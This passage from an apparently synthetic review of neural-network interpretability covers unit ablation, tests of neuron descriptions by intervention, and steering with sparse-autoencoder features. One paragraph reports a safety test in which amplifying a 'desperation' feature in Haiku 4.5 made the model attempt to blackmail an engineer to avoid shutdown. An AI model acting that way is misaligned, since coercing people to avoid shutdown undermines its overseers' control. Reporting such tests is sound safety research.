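But a unit can be readable without strongly preferring one class. Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes, and one of its units detects fur. Its activation averages 4 on cats, dogs, deer and horses, and 0 on the other six classes. Then μ_rest = (3 × 4 + 6 × 0)/9 = 1.33, and the selectivity is again 0.5. A person could describe the fur unit in one word, yet it scores no higher than the first unit, which responds to some extent to everything. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) notes that researchers had used both selectivity and the readability of synthetic images as evidence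 for units dedicated to a single object, although it was unclear whether the two measures agree.

### Switching off one unit at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than less selective ones. They used a small network trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the error on test images increased.

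In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

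The researchers also switched off randomly chosen units in increasingly large groups. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, those that did best on new images also lost accuracy more slowly. These results show how much a network relies on small sets of units, but because the groups were random, they don't compare selective units with unselective ones.

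In their summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett conclude that interpretable neurons are no more important than confusing ones. But Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur, and they say in the paper that it is unclear whether the result applies to such features.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides what a selective unit does. For example, they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

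Each class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms together add only (23 + 15)/365 ≈ 0.1 points to that average. Some classes also improve slightly when a unit is missing, which makes the overall drop even smaller.

This makes the two studies compatible. Suppose that in a network with ten classes, removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on one class and doesn't affect the others, while removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy by 2 points on every class. Both removals lower overall accuracy by 2 points, so the selective unit is no more important overall, but it matters much more for one class. Zhou and colleagues found that removing AlexNet's more selective units tended to lower overall accuracy less, but lower accuracy on the most affected class more.

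For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since each class has only 200 test images and some drops will be large by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's axes at random and removed the new directions one at a time. The worst drops were smaller for these random directions, so chance does not explain the whole effect.

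They also measured how well each unit matched a labelled concept, using the intersection-over-union score from *Network Dissection*. This score is closer to readability than class selectivity, because the concepts include parts, textures and colours. Removing units with a better match did more damage to the worst-affected class, but the relationship was weaker than for selectivity.

The concept scores predicted which class a unit mattered to most about as well as selectivity did. A simple classifier that used the concept scores was right for 38.67% of units in networks it had not seen, against 38.08% for one that used selectivity. If each of the two test networks had AlexNet's usual 256 units in this layer, the difference is three units out of 512. Guessing at random among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time.

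Another experiment suggests that a network can perform almost as well with fewer readable units. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half of the units in this layer at each step. Its accuracy was only 2% lower, but it had far fewer units that matched a concept, and removing any single unit did much less damage to individual classes.

### Changing selectivity during training

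Switching off one unit at a time can underestimate the importance of selectivity, because other units may do the same job. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites work by Amjad and colleagues, who also found that single selective units were unimportant. But when they switched off units cumulatively, the results suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Switching off units also cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units.

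Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training. They minimised

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity,

where a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. This is a stronger test of whether a network needs selective units, because the whole network can adapt to having fewer of them, and no duplicate unit escapes the penalty. They trained 20 copies of each network at every setting.

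| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | fell by 0.5 points |

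Rewarding selectivity had the opposite effect. In ResNet-18, even the smallest reward significantly lowered accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the most selective weighted combination of units. The highest selectivity they found generally fell too, so the penalty had not merely moved it. But in the last two convolutional layers the maximum hardly changed, so class-selective directions remained available close to the output even though individual units had become less selective.

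These experiments show that image classifiers can work well with much less class selectivity, but not that they can work without readable units. A network with low selectivity might still have clear detectors for fur or wheels, and nobody tested whether people could read its units. The penalty may also have improved accuracy in some way other than by lowering selectivity, since many restrictions on training help networks do better on new images.

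Selectivity may also matter more during training than afterwards. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing selectivity during the first passes through the training data impaired learning.

### Removing and adding objects

Another approach is to test whether clearly labelled units do what their labels suggest. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), using a VGG-16 network trained to recognise the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell that class from the others.

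The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on this test.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes gave similar results. On average, removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on different ones, so the drop was not just due to choosing units that happened to matter for the test images.

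Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched labelled concepts better than units that were important for one class or none. This is the most direct evidence that more readable units matter more. But in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, removing units that matched a concept well lowered overall accuracy less than removing units that matched poorly. The two studies used different networks, and a ranking within each class doesn't show how much accuracy drops when a unit is removed. A unit could be in the top four for ten classes even if removing it lowers accuracy on each by only a point or two.

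Interventions are easier to interpret in a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The units act before the image exists, so researchers label them by comparing their activations with the objects in the finished image. In a generator trained on pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. This reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 images. Buildings stayed in place, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

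Forcing 20 door units to a high value added doors, but only where a door made sense. The doors' size and style varied with the building. The change worked especially well where there was already a window, and had almost no effect in the sky or on a tree. Saying that these units add doors is therefore an incomplete causal description, because their effect depends on the rest of the image.

An earlier study, *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), shows how redundancy or context can limit such interventions. Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows from generated images of conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that the generator treats some objects as essential to a scene.

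In the same study, people correctly predicted how a group of units affected the output by inspecting examples. They looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each unit and picked out 20 units that seemed to produce visual flaws. Removing these units reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, and people preferred the new images 72.4% of the time. Removing 20 random units left the distance at 43.17, and people preferred those images 49.9% of the time.

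The tree and door experiments began with clearly labelled units, so they don't show that units without a clear label have less effect. Forcing door units on in the sky may also put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Even switching units off requires choosing a replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, so a unit's measured importance depends partly on the method.

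### Few direct comparisons since then

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare readability scores for units in image networks with the effects of ablating those units. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still lists the 2018 studies by Morcos and Zhou among the three studies closest to its own work on neuron importance.

Some recent studies use relevant methods but don't test whether the readable units are the ones the network needs. In their 2026 study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues chose the features that contributed most to the classifier's predictions on a fixed set of images. People could usually locate these features, but the study had no comparison group of unimportant ones. *LINE* (2026) describes a "causal" test that removes a labelled object, such as a volcano, from a photograph and checks whether the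 unit's activation falls. This test shows what activates the unit but doesn't measure the unit's effect on the network.

Pruning experiments come closer to answering this question. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) reports that removing units classed as uninterpretable from a ResNet-18 reduced accuracy only a little. Removing random units reduced it slightly more, but the researchers retrained the classifier afterwards, which could have repaired much of the damage. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), removing "unknown" neurons also did less harm than removing random ones. Those neurons had only small activations for both images and text, which alone might explain why removing them did less harm.

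In the largest comparison, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025, *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*) used an automated method to label all 65,536 SAE features for a layer of CLIP's image encoder and score how well each label fitted. They then tested steering by fixing each feature at a set value while a language model that receives CLIP's output described a blank white image in one word. A feature counted as steerable if that word was close in meaning to its label.

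| | Steerability above average | Steerability below average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability above average | 12,348 | 13,022 |
| Interpretability below average | 16,403 | 23,763 |

By these counts, 49% of the more interpretable features were also more steerable, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between the two classifications is only about 0.08. This may overstate the relationship, because both scores use the same label, and a wrong label would tend to lower both. Kulkarni and colleagues used steering rather than ablation, so their results don't show whether the network needs these features to process ordinary images.

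## What happens when a feature's description is tested by intervention?

A description can match many of the texts that activate a unit but poorly predict what happens when someone changes the unit. In the first large test of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, using the descriptions to choose which neurons to change worked little better than choosing at random. Researchers have since written descriptions based on a unit's effect on the output. These predict the results of some interventions better but can miss effects that pass through later layers. Researchers disagree about how much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest activations, which are the ones most descriptions cover.

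### All the right words and no others

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats a description as a claim about a set of words. A neuron described as responding to "years between 2000 and 2003" should fire on "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and on nothing else. The researchers tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, in two steps:

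1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one into a sentence. The researchers recorded whether the neuron fired on it.
2. The researchers searched a large collection of text for words on which the neuron did fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the description.

On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions (precision), and 50% of the words that made them fire fit the description (recall). These give the F1 of 0.56 mentioned earlier, since 2 × 0.64 × 0.50/(0.64 + 0.50) = 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so GPT-4's descriptions contained some information about their neurons.

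A neuron described as responding to "color-related words" shows both kinds of error. It fired on a sky in shades of violet and pink but not on a garden in shades of magenta. It also fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

The test counted any activation above zero as firing. GPT-4 had written the descriptions from each neuron's strongest examples, so recall may be low partly because the descriptions were not meant to cover weak activations. The low precision is harder to explain this way, because even the slightest activation on "magenta" would have counted as a success.

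Many descriptions were also too vague to test strictly. More than 30% of the descriptions in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". The researchers ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Two people could accept that description and make opposite predictions about a sentence about mozzarella.

A concept might be spread over several neurons with similar descriptions, so the researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise each concept from a group of neurons. F1 rose to 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose descriptions were closest to the concept, compared with 0.69 for 16 neurons chosen at random from one layer. A classifier can evidently recover a concept from almost any 16 neurons, and the descriptions were little help in choosing them.

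### Swapping a neuron's value

These tests concern only what activates a neuron. To find out whether the network uses the described concept, the researchers swapped a neuron's activation between two prompts. The procedure for a neuron that supposedly represents years is as follows:

1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with "2024".
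2. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the model on the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. Later layers recompute their values from there.
4. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer "2001". If it still answers "2024", the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task.

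In the notation used earlier, the model's normal answer to a base prompt b is g(a(b), r(b)). The swap produces g(a(s), r(b)), where s is the source prompt. A prompt pair passes the test if this equals the model's answer to s, and the score for a task is the share of pairs that pass.

Because single neurons rarely control an answer, the researchers swapped whole groups at once. They covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 80,000 of the GPT-4 descriptions, or 27%. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, comparing two years, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on:

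- by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept;
- by how consistently they fired on the concept's words and stayed quiet on other words in the test prompts;
- at random.

Neurons ranked by GPT-4's descriptions transferred the concept about as often as neurons ranked at random, except when the concept was numbers. For numbers, ranking by description did better than random ranking but far worse than ranking by measured activations. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as the description predicted.

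The ranking by measured activations did much better on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this ranking accounted for 80% of the whole layer's causal effect. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so the top 20% is 1,280 neurons, which is still a lot for one concept.

This ranking succeeded and, like GPT-4's descriptions, relies only on what activates a neuron. Information about activations can therefore help predict which neurons matter, and the descriptions may have failed mainly because they were inaccurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, though, because the ranking used activations on the test prompts themselves.

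The swap test can also reject a description that is true. Suppose a neuron activates at 6 on every year and 0 on everything else. "Fires on years" describes it perfectly, but swapping its activation between "2000" and "2023" replaces a 6 with a 6 and changes nothing. A neuron can pass only if its activation differs between years, which most descriptions don't imply. As with ablation, other neurons may carry the same information, so a failed swap shows only that the neuron doesn't control the answer by itself.

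### Running the network on predicted activations

Bills and colleagues had already proposed a less demanding intervention, called ablation scoring. As before, a simulator reads a description and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The researchers then put the predicted activations into GPT-2 in place of the real ones and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, the score is

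1 − (change with simulated activations)/(change with the neuron fixed at its mean),

where the changes are averages over many texts. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If fixing the neuron at its mean changes the probabilities by 0.010 and the simulated activations change them by 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, and a simulation no better than the mean scores 0.

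Ablation scoring, like the test Tigges and colleagues used, penalises errors most where later layers depend on the neuron. Correlation does not account for this dependence.

Ablation scoring takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation. According to Atkinson and Feucht, they found it a reasonable proxy for the ablation score. But agreement between the two scores is limited evidence that a description captures a neuron's effects, because both reward accurate predictions of its activations. If the predictions are exact, substituting them for the real activations leaves the network's output unchanged, whatever the neuron does. Someone could therefore get a perfect ablation score without knowing what the activations cause.

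The two scores can agree even though GPT-4's descriptions did poorly in the swap test, because the swap test measures something different. It measures whether changing the activations changes the output in the way the described concept implies, whereas ablation scoring measures whether a description predicts activations accurately where errors would affect the output.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, adapted ablation scoring to image networks. They also replaced single labels with weighted lists of concepts, so that the description of a neuron might be 3 × dog + 1 × pet. For an image x, the predicted activation is

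s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …,

where P(c|x) is the probability that the image contains concept c, as estimated by a model that compares images with text. If that model gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 1.0 for "pet", the predicted activation is 3.7. Before inserting the predictions into the network, Oikarinen and Weng rescaled them to fit the neuron's real range.

Descriptions from earlier methods, which usually gave one label per neuron, scored poorly in this test. The weighted lists scored more than three times as high. A neuron's activation can take many values, so a single label that is either present or absent leaves out much of what the neuron passes to the rest of the network.

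### Describing the effect instead of the cause

Both ablation scoring and the swap test start from descriptions of what activates a neuron. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which introduced detection and fuzzing, also tries describing what a feature does to the output, and gives two reasons for doing so.

One is that a feature's effect may be simpler than its cause. Their example is the feature mentioned earlier that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. It activates wherever such a word is likely to come next, so a complete account of its inputs would have to explain how the model predicts those words. Its description scored only 0.6 in detection, where guessing scores 0.5. As models become more capable, the causes of a feature's activation may become harder to understand, even when its effect remains easy to recognise.

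The other reason is that people who want to steer a model need to know what a feature causes. Evidence from interventions may also hold up better on new kinds of text than a correlation found in one dataset.

To score a description of an effect, the researchers let the model continue a prompt once normally and once with the feature amplified. A second language model reads each continuation and estimates how probable the description is as an account of the text. If z is the description, i the continuation with the intervention and g the normal one, the score is

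S = average of [log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)].

For example, if log p(z | g) is −30 and log p(z | i) is −28, then S = 2. The second model assigns the description a probability e², or about 7.4, times as high given the altered text. An irrelevant description should be about equally likely given either text, so it should score about 0.

A very strong intervention can make any direction look meaningful, because an effect like the model writing "reputation" over and over is easy to describe. The researchers therefore compared interventions of equal strength, measured by how far each shifted the model's next-token probabilities.

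One experiment compared features from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B with two baselines: features from an SAE with random weights, and real features with randomly assigned descriptions. Real features with their own descriptions scored higher than both, and their lead over random features grew with stronger interventions. The effects of learned features are therefore easier to describe than those of random features, and descriptions don't score well just because they would suit any strange text.

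Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose activations were hard to describe tended, if anything, to have effects that were easier to describe. The researchers conclude that some features with low ratings would make sense if people looked at their outputs. But the two scores came from different descriptions of each feature, one written from its inputs and the other from its effects, so the comparison doesn't test whether a good description of a feature's activations predicts its effect.

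The result also comes from a single layer about three quarters of the way through the model. Features that mainly promote particular words are more likely to occur there than in the early layers, where a feature's output still goes through many more steps.

### Reading the effect from the weights

Generating text for every feature takes time, so researchers often estimate a feature's effect directly from the model's weights. At the end of a language model, a matrix U turns the residual stream h into a score for every possible next token, Uh. Adding α units of a feature's direction d changes the stream to h + αd and, apart from a rescaling step, the scores to

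U(h + αd) = Uh + αUd.

The largest entries of Ud belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found the feature that links business competition with war, wrote descriptions from lists of these tokens. They also wrote descriptions from the tokens that became more likely when they amplified a feature. Both kinds of description captured the effects of steering better than descriptions written from texts that activate the feature. Combining descriptions of inputs and outputs worked best on tests of both.

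But Ud covers only the direct path from the feature to the output. The change αd also passes through every later layer, where it may activate or suppress other features. Two features can promote the same words directly and still have different effects through these later features.

Goel and colleagues, for example, studied two "green" features. The one that had no effect on the model's answer to the question about grass feeds into features for hexadecimal colour codes. The one that changed the answer connects to later features for colour names in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green".

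To find these connections, the researchers combined the weights between two features with statistics on how often the features are active together. A connection could rank highly on weights alone even if the two features are almost never active in the same text.

Three features that all seemed to be about blue gave a similar result when the model was asked the colour of a sapphire. One connects to later features for naming the colour, another to features for red, green and blue as a group, and the third to features for colours in general. Inhibiting the first changed the model's answer from "blue" to "red", while inhibiting either of the others left it unchanged.

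The researchers then tested whether a language model could use such information. For each of the ten groups, Opus 4.7 ranked the three to five candidates by how likely each was to change the answer. If the right feature ranks kth out of n, the score is (k − 1)/(n − 1), so second place among four candidates scores 1/3. The researchers repeated each ranking with the candidates listed in different orders and averaged the results.

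| Information about each feature | Average score (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Top activating texts | 0.457 |
| Top texts and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top texts and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Information about which tokens a feature directly promotes hardly improved the ranking, while information about its connections to later features helped more. Even with all three kinds of information, Opus 4.7 often ranked the wrong feature first.

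Ten groups are too few for firm conclusions. With four candidates, the score of a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.37. If Opus 4.7 had consistent preferences that were unrelated to the truth, its average over ten groups would have a standard error of about 0.37/√10 = 0.12. The best result, 0.355, is only 0.145 below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Comparisons between rows are more reliable because every row uses the same groups, but one or two groups could still account for much of the improvement. The results are also weak evidence of how often descriptions fail in general, because the researchers deliberately chose similar candidates for each group.

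Choosing the wrong feature could matter in safety testing. Goel and colleagues looked for features related to desperation in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic. In their test scenario, an AI assistant learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him over an affair. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features made it attempt blackmail when amplified. That feature's later connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it, even though their top texts and promoted tokens looked similar.

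### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's effect on the output is simpler than its activations suggest. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of weights, w, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap used this to reconsider neurons that had seemed to mix unrelated things, such as the one that adds "John" to facts about both a password cracker and a Gospel. The sign of that neuron's activation also matters. The neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate that is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds a multiple of −w. Someone who looked up the tokens that w promotes would find the ones that the neuron suppresses.

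Shone and Dunlap checked their readings by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a list of the words a neuron promotes can be informative even when the neuron is far from the end of the model.

Their finding, mentioned earlier, that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once is a strong answer to the objection that a neuron's contribution is itself a mixture. It doesn't show that people can predict when the neuron will contribute, or that the model needs the contribution. "Adds 'John'" describes what the neuron contributes, but someone would still have to explain why it does so for these two facts and not for every mention of a John.

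Removing one such neuron also usually doesn't make the model get a fact wrong. Shone and Dunlap found that this generally takes changes to many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. This fits the failure of single-neuron swaps in GPT-2. If 20 neurons all add some support for "John", each can have an accurate causal description, and the model may still answer "John" when any one of them is removed. To test such a description, researchers would have to measure whether removing the neuron makes "John" less likely, since checking only whether the answer changes would miss most of these effects.

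Output readings also help with steering. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using both the texts that activate the neurons and the neurons' outputs. The weights of these neurons steered models about as well as directions learned through training in other methods.

### How much do the strongest activations matter?

A description that passes an intervention test may still cover only part of what a unit does, because most descriptions are based on the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. These descriptions leave out more when more of the unit's effect comes from inputs that activate it less strongly.

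Oikarinen and Weng measured this in ResNet-50. They set each unit to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the unit and calculated what share of the total change came from those at the top:

| Images included | Share of the unit's effect | Effect per image, compared with the average image |
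|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Top 1,000 | 10.2% | 5.1 times |
| Top 5,000 | 31.4% | 3.1 times |
| Top 25,000 | 77.5% | 1.5 times |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Strongly activating images matter more individually, but there are so few of them that they contribute little to the total effect. One earlier method for describing units uses only the top 15 images, which account for about 0.25% of the effect.

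A unit's weaker activations can also represent something different from its strongest ones. One unit in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so the description "snow and skiing" would miss one of its two roles. Another responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths, so "birds" would be a fair description.

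Tigges and colleagues found the opposite in a language model, where most of the neurons' influence came from extreme activations. The results differ partly because the two groups define "strongest" differently. The range that Tigges and colleagues consider strong contains about 6% of activations, whereas the top 100 images make up 0.2% of ImageNet's validation set. But even the top 10% of images account for less than a third of the effect in ResNet-50, so the definitions can't explain the whole disagreement.

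The groups also add up effects differently. Oikarinen and Weng ignore whether a change helps or harms the network, so if removing a unit raises the loss by 0.01 on one image and lowers it by 0.01 on another, they count a total effect of 0.02. Tigges and colleagues removed many weak activations together and measured the average loss, where these two changes would cancel out. Thousands of small effects in both directions could therefore look important by the first method and unimportant by the second. The average loss shows whether the network can do without the weak activations, but someone explaining a particular prediction may care about an effect even if an opposite effect on another text cancels it out.

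The experiment that removed 92.2% of activations also ranked them differently from Oikarinen and Weng. It compared neurons with each other on each token and kept the most active ones, while Oikarinen and Weng compared inputs for a single unit. A neuron that is always moderately active might never be among the strongest on any token, so the first experiment would remove it every time, even when its activation was at the top of its own range.

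Another difference is that a unit in ResNet-50 is a channel averaged over the whole image, whereas a language model's neuron has a separate activation for every token. A channel with a value of 10 in one of 49 positions and 0 everywhere else has an average of about 0.2, lower than that of a channel with a value of 1 everywhere. A strong local response can therefore look like a weak activation, and its effect will then count towards the lower part of the range.

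The networks may also differ. In ResNet-50, the top 10% of images account for 12% of the effect in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers, so the importance of strong activations varies even within one network. inneratom-ai found that larger language models can predict text with a smaller share of their neurons. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is much larger than ResNet-50, and it also sends each token to a few groups of neurons, which could make strong activations more selective.

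Researchers could separate these explanations by using one procedure on both networks. They would rank the activations within each neuron, remove them one range at a time, and report both the average change in loss and the total change regardless of sign. If weak activations in the language model had a large total effect but a small average one, the disagreement would come mostly from how the effects were counted. If both were small, strong activations would matter more in that model than in ResNet-50, and descriptions based on them would leave out less of what the neurons do.

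## Do higher-rated features steer a language model better?

Higher-rated features steer a language model better on average, but only slightly. In a comparison of 90 SAEs, those whose features had higher automated ratings tended to steer better, with many exceptions. A quick test of how a feature changes the next token is a better guide to steering than the texts that activate the feature. A feature that is useless for steering can still be essential to how the network performs a task.

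### How researchers score steering

Many studies use AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers amplify one feature while the model follows an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem. A second language model reads the result and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities:

- **Concept (C):** the intended concept appears in the text.
- **Instruction (I):** the text is relevant to the instruction.
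- **Fluency (F):** the text reads naturally.

The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any of them is 0. The highest possible score is 2. A text with 2 points for concept and 1 each for the other qualities scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. A fluent poem that never mentions the concept scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. A text that repeats the word "baseball" forever also scores 0, because it isn't fluent.

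The best steering strength varies between features, so researchers usually try several. They use some of the instructions to choose the best one and the rest to calculate the score.

### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separate features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly influence the output. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most strongly according to the model's output weights, then calculate two scores.

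The *input score* measures whether the feature fires on the same tokens it promotes. The researchers collect texts that activate the feature, take the token that activates it most in each text, and calculate the share of these tokens on the list of 20.

The *output score* measures whether amplifying the feature really promotes the listed tokens. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is r out of V possible tokens and its probability is p, they calculate

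P = (1 − r/V)p.

The output score is P with the feature strongly amplified minus P without amplification. For a token near the top of the ranking, r/V is almost 0, so P is close to the token's probability. If amplification raises that probability from nearly 0 to 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

One feature in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Moderate amplification had no visible effect on the topic, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in a later layer that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

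Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features in any layer scored high on both, and those that did often promoted a word associated with the feature's main word. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

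Features with high output scores steered better. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in each steered text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether a feature promotes those tokens. AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge checks for a concept rather than particular tokens.

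| Method, on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement the researchers describe is relative to AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own rerun, the scores rose by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

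Their rerun may have scored higher than the original partly because they averaged each quality over several texts before taking the harmonic mean, while AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each text first. If one text has 2, 2 and 0 points for concept, instruction and fluency, and another has 0, 2 and 2, both score 0 on AxBench. Averaging the qualities first gives 1, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.2.

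Arad and colleagues conclude that the inputs that activate a feature are of little use for predicting whether it will steer well. But the input score doesn't measure how readable a feature is. A feature that fires on words likely to come just before "hair" would have an input score of 0, even if a person could describe it perfectly. The experiment shows that the features that detect a word are usually different from those that promote it, but it leaves open whether readable features steer better than unreadable ones.

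### Ninety dictionaries compared

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, directly compared ratings with steering performance. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model they used five SAE architectures at six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

The researchers measured each SAE's readability by averaging the detection scores of 100 features, each tested on 14 texts. Ten of these texts were random, so a judge that always predicted "no activation" could be right about 71% of the time. The researchers then steered with the same 100 features and averaged their AxBench scores.

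The rank correlation between the two averages was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This is Kendall's correlation, which compares every possible pair of SAEs. If the better-rated SAE steers better in a share p of the pairs, and there are no ties, then

τ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so p = (1 + 0.298)/2 ≈ 0.65. The better-rated SAE would therefore steer better in about 2,600 of the 4,005 pairs and worse in about 1,400. The confidence interval corresponds to between 58% and 71% of pairs, while choosing at random would be right in 50%.

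The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs. Each row below compares 15 SAEs.

| Active features per token | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.543 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.352 | 0.074 |
| 160 | 0.181 | 0.382 |
| 320 | 0.181 | 0.367 |
| 520 | −0.219 | 0.284 |
| 820 | −0.048 | 0.848 |

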